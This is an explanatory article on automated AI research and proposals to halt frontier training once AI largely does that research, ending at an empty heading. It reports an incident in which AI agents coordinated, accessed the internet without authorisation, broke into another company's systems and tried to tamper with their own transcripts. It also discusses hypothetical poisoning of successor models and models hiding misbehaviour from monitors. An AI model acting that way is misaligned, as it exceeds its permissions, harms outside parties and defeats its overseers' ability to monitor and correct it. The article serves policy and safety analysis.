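# Automated AI research as a trigger for halting frontier AI training

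## What automating AI research means, and what a halt trigger is

Automating AI research means having AI systems do some or all of the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI systems. The leading developers, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), already do this on a large scale and expect to do more of it. Some proposals would have companies or governments agree in advance to stop training more capable models once AI does most of this work. A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated response. Here the response is a halt to frontier training, which is training intended to produce models more capable than any that exist. Limits on the release or use of models that developers have already trained are a separate measure.

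### How developers make a frontier model

AI research starts with an idea for improving a model's design, data or learning method. Researchers design an experiment to test the idea, engineers write the code, and the team tries it on a small model because a full-size trial would cost far too much. Changes that work there go into the large pretraining run, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing by adjusting billions of internal values, called weights. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Finally, the developer evaluates what the model can do and whether it is safe to release, and uses the findings to develop new ideas.

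In practice, the work doesn't divide so neatly into stages. The research organisation Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by stage of training but decided against it, partly because a task like writing experiment code turns up at every stage. Its list instead groups more than sixty tasks by the kind of work they involve: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The sequence is still good enough for asking where AI now does the work.

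AI contributes least at the start of the research process, when people decide what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the company's AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) produced up to August, and that people still choose the priorities. Anthropic has tried to measure the judgement that such decisions require. For *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its staff picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It rated the best model's suggestion higher 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, it rated the models'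 suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The second figure probably deserves more weight, since the first sample consists of human mistakes.

The agents are further along in designing experiments, at least when given a clear target. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Problems with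 a ready-made score suit this kind of search unusually well, and a lot of frontier research has no such score.

AI has taken over coding more than any other part of AI research, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. This roughly matches what researchers told Epoch AI in interviews for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), where they expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Human review of all the new code has since become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

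Small test runs are also being automated. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of experimental models. In this account, humans direct the experiments, and AI systems run them and correct much of their own work. On large runs, agents do more monitoring and maintenance, which is still valuable. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude tested one setting after another and found the responsible debugging flag in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded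 that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

In reinforcement learning and evaluation, developers have also for years used existing models to grade the attempts of new ones. Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier for much the same purpose. This saves a lot of labour, but a judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging.

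### Assistant, delegate, successor-builder

The automation of AI research can be divided into three stages, though the boundaries between them aren't sharp. In the first, a person does the task with AI as an assistant, asking the model for a snippet of code, an explanation or a second opinion. Anthropic's staff worked this way between 2023 and 2025, copying text from a chatbot into their editors.

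In the second stage, AI does whole tasks under human direction. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic rates its own work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company found full autonomy in no area it measured. Late 2026 therefore belongs to the second stage. OpenAI is also aiming for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which, as Fortune (2026) describes it, could set its own research questions and run experiments with less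 human input. The second stage covers a wide range of autonomy, and such a system would be near its most autonomous end.

The third stage is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which do the same in turn, without human involvement. Some companies use the term without "full" to mean any contribution by AI to making the next model. Recursive self-improvement in this looser sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

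The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the phrase now refers to any period in which this loop greatly speeds up AI progress. Scribner quotes Good as saying that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

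Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything. It doesn't cover the long period before that, which may matter more for policy. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If that happens, a trigger set at the third stage could fire after much of the acceleration has already taken place.

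### Faster people, faster organisations, faster progress

Claims about acceleration conflate at least three quantities. The first is uplift, which is how much faster a person or team works with AI than without it. The second is the speed of a whole research organisation, which differs from uplift because members wait for one another and for shared machines. The third is the pace of progress, which is how fast the models improve on a stated measure compared with a stated earlier period.

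Simple arithmetic shows why the first can be large while the others stay modest. Suppose that coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it ten times faster. In a 40-hour week, 16 hours of coding shrink to 1.6, the other 24 hours stay as they were, and the same work now takes 25.6 hours. The whole goes 40/25.6, or about 1.56 times, faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then

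overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time at all, the work as a whole would go only 1.67 times faster, because 24 hours of other work would remain. To make the whole three times faster, AI would have to provide the same tenfold speedup on about 74% of the work.

People do more coding when it takes less time, but the formula assumes that they keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, so presumably no one would have started it without Claude. Work like this raises a person's output much more than it speeds up research.

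Faster research may not speed up overall progress by the same factor, because models improve through both better methods and larger training runs, and faster research directly affects only the methods. If each supplied half of the improvement (an invented split), research that runs 1.56 times faster would make progress only 1.28 times faster.

A gap of this kind appeared at Anthropic. The nonprofit METR studied internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (the 95%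 confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

On the invented even split, a pace of 1.9 would require research to run 2.8 times faster, which is still far below 12. Part of the difference may be overestimation, since the twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and earlier METR research found that developers can overrate how much AI helps them. The baselines also differ. The employees were comparing themselves with a world without AI, whereas the benchmark comparison is with a period when Anthropic's engineers already had coding agents. The two numbers are not interchangeable, so anyone writing a trigger based on research going "twice as fast" needs to specify which measure they mean.

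### Three uses of computing power

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of AI research that AI has not sped up limit how fast the whole can go, and one of those parts is the supply of computing power, or compute. Training compute is used for the runs that produce a finished model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, mostly at smaller scale, and Epoch AI considers it no less essential because experiments lead to further progress. Inference compute is used to run a model after training, whether the model is answering customers or working as a research agent. Inference has become a serious research expense. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of it a day at the company's public prices.

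The labels describe uses, and the same chips can often serve all three. Reinforcement learning blurs the labels further, since the model has to run to produce the attempts it learns from. Compute also moves to other work when someone restricts one use. After OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model on August 7, the computing power allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop. A halt to frontier training would, on its face, restrict only the first use, so whoever designs it has to decide how the freed chips may be used.

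### The parts of a trigger

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A full design also has to specify what action the trigger requires and who must take it.

The condition can refer to a capability (AI can do a given kind of research unaided), to a share of the work, or to the pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy contains a condition of the last kind, a doubling of the pace through AI-assisted research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared this condition met in November 2026 based on what it expected from future models. A condition on the share of work is only as good as the list of tasks behind it, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its own list would miss progress that future systems might make by routes that look nothing like human research. A condition on pace needs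 a trusted measure of progress and enough months of scores to show a change.

Someone then has to judge whether the condition holds, and competent judges can disagree over the same models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside judges also depend on the access they get. Anthropic gave METR access to a great deal of private data, then redacted from the published assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Without such an arrangement, the public has little to go on. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automation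 as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

A pause can be much narrower than the word suggests. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, and other research continued. Here, a halt means stopping every training run meant to surpass existing models, regardless of the method used or whether the developer plans a release.

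A company can commit to a halt trigger on its own at any time. Anthropic believes a pause by one developer would accomplish much less than a joint one, because it would mainly change which developer is ahead. A joint pause would require competing developers and their governments to accept matching limits, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, notes that no treaty obliges them to.

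How a halt would end tends to get the least attention. It might end on a fixed date, when developers show that they have met some safety standard, or when the parties agree to lift it. If nobody knows how to meet the standard, a temporary halt becomes a ban in practice. A fixed date avoids this, but training then resumes whether or not the safety work is finished.

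## Why this capability is proposed as the point to stop

Developers already watch their models for several dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The argument for stopping at automated AI research, rather than at one of these other capabilities, has four premises.

1. AI research is itself work that AI can do. This is an empirical claim, and for much of the work the evidence is good.
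2. Better AI does the research faster, so still better AI arrives sooner. This is also empirical, but the evidence is mixed.
3. Progress then outruns people's understanding of the models and their efforts to make them safe. This is a forecast, and it depends on how large the speed-up is and how much of it safety work shares.
4. Developers may then pass later danger points without seeing them. This is mostly an inference from the other premises, though developers could test parts of it.

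To support a halt, someone who accepts all four must also make the value judgement that the risks of continuing outweigh the benefits a halt would delay.

AI systems have begun to do modest research from start to finish. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that one automated pipeline came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can be less strict than the main conference. Extending the recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, they tentatively project that it will be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. But they also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days.

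The evidence that this speeds up progress is more mixed. Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to IFP, a US think tank. METR attributed most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic to AI. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research investment and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

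A large speed-up would matter more if other things did not speed up with it, and Chan, Winter and colleagues doubt that everything would. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, ship them and give them to one patient at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence might keep pace because both are largely digital.

Safety research is also largely digital, and the Claude agents that did so well in Anthropic's supervision experiment were doing it. But safety is harder to measure than capability, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour. Agents do best with a clear score to aim at, so automation may well advance capabilities more than safety.

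Automated AI research could speed up progress so much that a developer misses later danger points. Suppose a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. If progress ran ten times faster than now, each round of tests would have to cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and a model could go from harmless to dangerous between two rounds. The developer could test ten times as often, but people would have a tenth of the time to interpret the results and decide what to do. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, adds that employees who see their company breaking its own safety policy may not have time to speak up.

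### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe more precisely how people could lose track of the research. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by finding and correcting errors in the agents' work.

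Automation can increase the amount of work that needs checking while reducing people's capacity to check it. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions to check, and they may make more errors than people do. Each decision may also have higher stakes if every new model is a bigger jump. The company may employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 researchers check 100 experiments a week, or five each. If agents raise the total to 1,000 and the company cuts the team to ten, each person has 100 to check, which is twenty times as many, and the experiments may also be harder to understand.

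Other effects narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to review it, agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. AI can also do some of the checking. Programmers similarly write complex software without looking at the underlying machine instructions, because the tools that translate their code are very reliable. Chan, Winter and colleagues, however, consider the reliable use of AI to oversee AI an unsolved problem, and say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

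Companies can pay for more oversight. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments where the models use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is expensive, but a large developer can clearly afford it. It is harder to say whether the monitoring is enough, because there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. Without that data, nobody can tell how large the gap in oversight is or whether it is growing.

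A missed error can also do more damage in AI research than in most software, because the research produces the models that will do later research. A misaligned model, with aims its developers did not intend, might alter training data or code so that its successor shares those aims. Both Forethought and Chan, Winter and colleagues call this "poisoning" the development process. This danger is still hypothetical, and the incident that Chan, Winter and colleagues discuss in most detail involved agents escaping containment, not poisoning.

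### How it differs from biological and cyber misuse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has thresholds for all three kinds of capability. OpenAI has been rewriting this version since the summer of 2026.

| | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" capability | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Amounts to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
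| Safeguards at "High" | Security controls; protection against misuse before release | The same, plus protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use | Security controls |
| "Critical" capability | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering of a threat unaided | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Fully automates AI research |
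| Response at "Critical" | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same | The same |

Other capabilities are therefore also tied to a halt, but the danger from automated research arises differently, so different safeguards would help.

Biological misuse requires a person who wants to cause harm and has access to a capable model. A developer can train the model to refuse, screen its users or withhold it. In automated research, the developer's own staff use the model for its intended purpose, so there is no harmful request to refuse and no hostile user to screen out. Withholding the model from the public also changes little, because the developer can still use it internally to build the next one.

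*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind describes the risk in terms of misuse of models that speed up AI progress. A thief who stole such a model could use it to build others, which is one reason OpenAI requires security controls at the High level. Those controls protect against outsiders, but automated AI research can run without any outsider being involved.

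The contrast with cyber capabilities is less clear. In July 2026, about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were meant to work separately on tests of their hacking ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues recount that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This happened before any release and without a malicious user. OpenAI now treats research and internal use as separate stages of risk, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. So a model that is good enough at hacking can also be dangerous inside the company. But automated research seems unique in that ordinary, successful use is enough for progress to outpace the people in charge of it, even if no agent escapes or breaks a rule.

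Automated AI research also brings forward models that are better at biology, hacking and persuasion, so a trigger based on biological capability may be reached earlier, leaving less time to prepare. It brings forward medical and scientific benefits too, so giving it up would mean losing more than giving up most other capabilities.

Commercial incentives also differ. A developer loses little when its model refuses to help with a pathogen, but OpenAI has made full automation of AI research a goal, and leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they expect it by 2028. A halt trigger set at this capability would require a company to stop just as it achieved what it had been working towards, so any company judging its own models would have a strong reason to conclude that they had not reached the threshold.

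OpenAI's handling of its cyber threshold shows how much a halt depends on the safeguards. Under its policy, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level, and it released the model the same month with stronger protections. Much of the cyber risk comes from people using a released model, so limiting what users can do with it helps. Comparable safeguards for automated research would have to keep the research itself under control, and refusing dangerous requests from the public would contribute almost nothing to that.

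### Power in one company or state

A separate worry applies even if the models do exactly as they are told. Forethought warns that a lab could develop AI safely and still gain an illegitimate amount of power by keeping tight control of an AI workforce that can out-think millions of top human experts. The public might know little about this, since the company could keep its most capable models internal while everyone else used weaker ones.

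A small lead could also become a large one. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a closed developer automated its research and then progressed ten times faster, it would make forty months' worth of progress at the old rate in the four months open models took to reach the point where the acceleration began. The gap in capability would have grown tenfold, even though open models were still only four months behind in time. A state's modest lead in military technology could become decisive in the same way, and that prospect might tempt a rival state to act first.

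Employees are also a check on power. A company or government that wants to do something illegitimate usually needs many of them to cooperate, and some may refuse, resign or tell the press. If AI does their work, fewer people have to cooperate.

IFP calls the risk of concentrated power speculative, though plausible if progress accelerates. New capabilities may spread quickly enough to keep rivals close, and superhuman performance in programming or mathematics would not immediately give a state new factories or weapons. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that the power to order a halt is also dangerous, because a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours.

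### What the 22-author paper claims

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* appeared in September 2026 with 22 authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

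The paper's central claim is that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, which could compress years of progress into months or less. Part of its case is an estimate of how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (short fragments of text) a day. On one benchmark, models used around 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now. Because the inputs are rough, the paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

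The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models do. It also counts only labour, and researchers without enough chips to test their ideas may not achieve much. The paper lists this shortage of chips among the frictions that could slow or prevent an explosion, along with diminishing returns, tasks that are hard to automate, and inherently slow processes such as training runs of three months or more. It describes the evidence on whether automation could overcome these frictions as preliminary and mixed, and concludes only that there is a coherent path to an explosion, consistent with what is known.

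They think the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They ask governments to obtain more information from companies, prepare society for the effects, and develop tools to constrain the process, which could include limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period and the ability to pause particular research workloads. They do not call for a halt to frontier training or name a threshold at which one should start. Their proposals fall far short of a halt, though a government that built the tools to constrain the process could impose one more easily.

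### Does the argument justify a halt, or only more oversight?

The 22 authors accept most of the premises without concluding that training should stop. If the problem is that checking falls behind, the natural remedy is more checking, with auditors inside the companies and better monitoring of the agents. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP takes a position related to that of the 22 authors and proposes thresholds for specific high-risk research activities. If a company crossed one, incentives would steer staff and computing power away from that activity and towards making research safer or putting existing AI to wider use. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does now.

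The objection is right that an oversight gap doesn't in itself call for a halt. A developer can close the gap by checking more or by producing less that needs checking. But if the agents' output keeps doubling and the capacity for reliable checking does not, adding auditors only delays the point at which the developer has to slow down or stop. Oversight also has to include the power to intervene, because discovering that nobody understands an experiment achieves little if the auditor cannot stop it.

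Many proposals for a pause already depend on safeguards in this way, allowing a developer to continue if it meets the safety conditions. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described company policies that would specify when further scaling would be too dangerous until protective measures improved. For automated research, Forethought would have a lab pause once AI had plausibly doubled the pace of software progress compared with 2020–23, unless the lab had adequate protections. These would include security strong enough to keep out a state, defences against poisoning, and approval of major decisions by an outside body. Exame reports that Pachocki proposed in November that developers agree on a common ceiling for capabilities until they can monitor their models better.

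The premises therefore support a halt that depends on the state of oversight better than one that starts automatically when AI does, say, 90% of the research. A developer with excellent checks might be safer at 90% than a careless one at 50%. The best reason to fix a point in advance anyway is that oversight may fail without anyone noticing, and a halt that waited for clear signs of failure would then come too late. This reason is stronger or weaker depending on how fast progress would become. If a slower pace would let the checks keep up, a complete stop needs a further justification, for instance that nobody could enforce a limit on the pace.

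## The view that AI should never be allowed to improve AI

If oversight can fail without anyone noticing, one response is to ban AI from improving AI before it starts doing so. Some scientists and campaigners would ban this entirely, or at least require a person's approval, however fast AI is progressing.

Supporters of a complete ban base their case largely on timing. If a halt starts only when AI does most of the research, people must recognise how far the speed-up has gone while it is happening, and companies must stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. A complete ban doesn't require anyone to measure the pace of research, and it leaves more room for error. An inspector who discovered a breach of the ban six months late would find AI doing a little of the research, whereas under the later trigger it might be doing nearly all of it.

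A ban on only superintelligence may come too late. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, argues for prohibiting AI vastly more capable than people. That ban alone would allow AI to keep improving AI until it was close to producing the prohibited system. The campaign policies in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would go further by prohibiting both superintelligence and its "precursors", including automated AI research.

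### The Beijing clause

The best-known version of the rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin founded it in 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). At the first dialogue they recommended red lines for AI systems, with any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately along with all its copies, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

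The group met again in Beijing on March 10–11, 2024, and this time agreed on five red lines. The one on self-improvement, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), rules out any system that would "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and this includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Without the extension to new systems, a developer could argue that a model that builds its successor has not improved *itself*.

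Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell signed the statement, which is not binding. Chinese officials came to the meeting, and Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took their attendance as a hint of tacit support, though tacit support would not commit China to anything. The signatories described how governments could enforce the red lines. Governments would register large training runs, and only countries whose rules met a common standard would get access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs.

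Whether a system is in breach depends heavily on two words in the clause, one of which is "able". Under a literal reading, a system is in breach if it can improve itself without approval, even if it never does. But what a system can do depends partly on what it has access to. A model might know how to train a successor and still be unable to, because it cannot reach its own weights or start a job on the company's chips. So a developer could perhaps comply by denying the model that access.

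The word "and" also matters, because it requires a person to assist as well as approve, though the signatories did not specify how much assistance is needed. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting, paraphrases the rule more loosely as a ban on systems that can "autonomously" replicate or improve. Under that wording, almost any real human contribution would exempt a system from the rule.

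The later dialogues turned to other matters, and none of the accounts below mentions a sharper clause on self-improvement. In Venice in September 2024, participants worked on how to enforce the Beijing lines, and *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists emergency preparedness among their three proposals. The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 dealt with misalignment. According to Tsinghua University's summary, the London declaration of 2026 concentrates on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and includes loss of control over autonomous systems among the broader challenges.

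The part of the Beijing clause about copying may have been adopted more widely than the part about improving. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement when it proposed its own red lines, and its examples included "unauthorized self-replication". Copying is easier to define because a copy either exists or doesn't, while people can disagree about whether a change is an improvement and who made it.

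### "No AIs improving AIs"

ControlAI's October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), is much stricter. It sets out policies meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and its first safety condition is "No AIs improving AIs". As worded, that condition has no exception for work that a person has approved.

The condition would prohibit AIs from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", a phrase that the blogger starship006 (2024) quotes in a critique of the plan. Developers could still use AI to write "trivial functions" or correct typos in code, but using a language model to train itself by optimising its parameters would be a breach. The aim is to keep the feedback loops "slow and supervisable, understandable and manageable by humans", and to stop anyone from using AI to get past the limits on AI development.

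This too is only a proposal, but ControlAI has drafted bills for the UK and the US, and reports that more than 20 British parliamentarians publicly supported its campaign within three months. Under its later policy list, a company would also have to show, before running any AI, that the system won't use a prohibited capability. Running one without showing this would be a breach even if nothing went wrong.

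In the same month, another campaign group, PauseAI (2024), proposed prohibiting the training of general models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 unless someone can guarantee their safety. The proposal counts a model as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, or if developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. It has no clause on self-improvement, so a company could use AI for as much research as it liked, provided that it did not train a model beyond the limit.

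### From "never" to "until"

On September 22, 2025, campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter urging governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines". The Wikipedia article *Global call for AI red lines* reports 200 initial signatories, including ten Nobel laureates. Many of them had also signed the Beijing statement, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The new letter, however, did not say what the lines should be, so a developer could not breach it by letting AI improve AI. This vagueness probably helped it attract so many signatories.

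A year later, political leaders avoided the subject in a similar way. The President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on September 21 with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada and South Africa. They wrote that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control" and suggested an international institution that could bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. They did not mention self-improvement or define any threshold. The call is not binding. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

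Three days later, civil-society groups restored the missing clause. *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". By September 28, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. The signatories objected that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and asked governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent bodies would verify. Governments have not yet agreed on that threshold, so there is no common limit for a company to breach.

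The Future of Life Institute, one of those signatories, wanted faster action. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) urged countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel attributed the demand to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely, so such a limit could cover anything from a coding assistant to a fully automated laboratory.

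These appeals are weaker than the view they grew out of, since "limit" is less than "forbid" and "until" allows the loop to start one day. The civil-society groups have in effect moved towards a threshold, although they want someone other than the developer to judge whether it has been reached.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested a quite different rule, under which the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. A rival could then use the top model to build a better one, so the frontier could still advance, contrary to Howard's view that it would by definition stand still. The rule might, however, slow progress and keep companies closer together. Howard opposes slowing self-improvement and offered the idea as a challenge to those who say they want to.

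### Four cases

No court or regulator has applied any of these wordings, so the verdicts below are only readings of the text.

| | Beijing clause | *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI's later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher uses a coding assistant | No breach | Depends on how much it writes | Probably no breach |
| A model generates training data for its successor | No breach if people order the data and run the training | Probably a breach | Unclear |
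| A program searches over training settings | No breach if a person sets it up | No breach if people wrote the program; probably a breach if a language model picks the settings | Unclear |
| Agents run experiments overnight | Depends on what counts as assistance | Almost certainly a breach | Probably a breach |

A researcher using the coding assistant asks for a function, edits it and decides whether to use it, which easily satisfies the Beijing clause. "Major role" is harder to apply because it doesn't specify how much time the assistant has to save. starship006 points out that many programmers let an assistant write a function they could have written more slowly themselves. When Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, it is hard to call its role minor, even if a person reviews every line.

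A model can shape its successor without writing any code, by producing training data. If a model writes a million practice problems with worked answers and the developer trains the next model on them, each answer helps to adjust the successor's weights. This comes close to the self-training that *A Narrow Path* forbids, and a model that grades its successor's attempts in reinforcement learning does something similar. The Beijing clause allows both, as long as people ordered the work and took part in it.

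A search over training settings can be a very simple program. It might try 50 combinations of settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, train a small model with each and keep the best. The ban in *A Narrow Path* covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, so it excludes a search program written by people. If a language model chose the combinations, the ban would probably apply, even though both searches might settle on the same values and produce the same successor. In an intermediate case, which starship006 would call trivial, a language model writes the search program and then plays no further part.

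Overnight experiments are the hardest case for the Beijing clause. Suppose a researcher approves a plan at six in the evening, and by morning the agents have run 100 experiments, dropped the failures, chosen follow-ups and written a report. The researcher approved the work, but nobody assisted during the night. A strict reader would call this a breach, while a lenient one would count choosing the goal and supplying the chips as assistance. The Claude agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment were in this position. A ban on AI improving AI would probably stop even safety research of that kind, because making a model easier to supervise is a way of improving it.

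### Too strict or too loose

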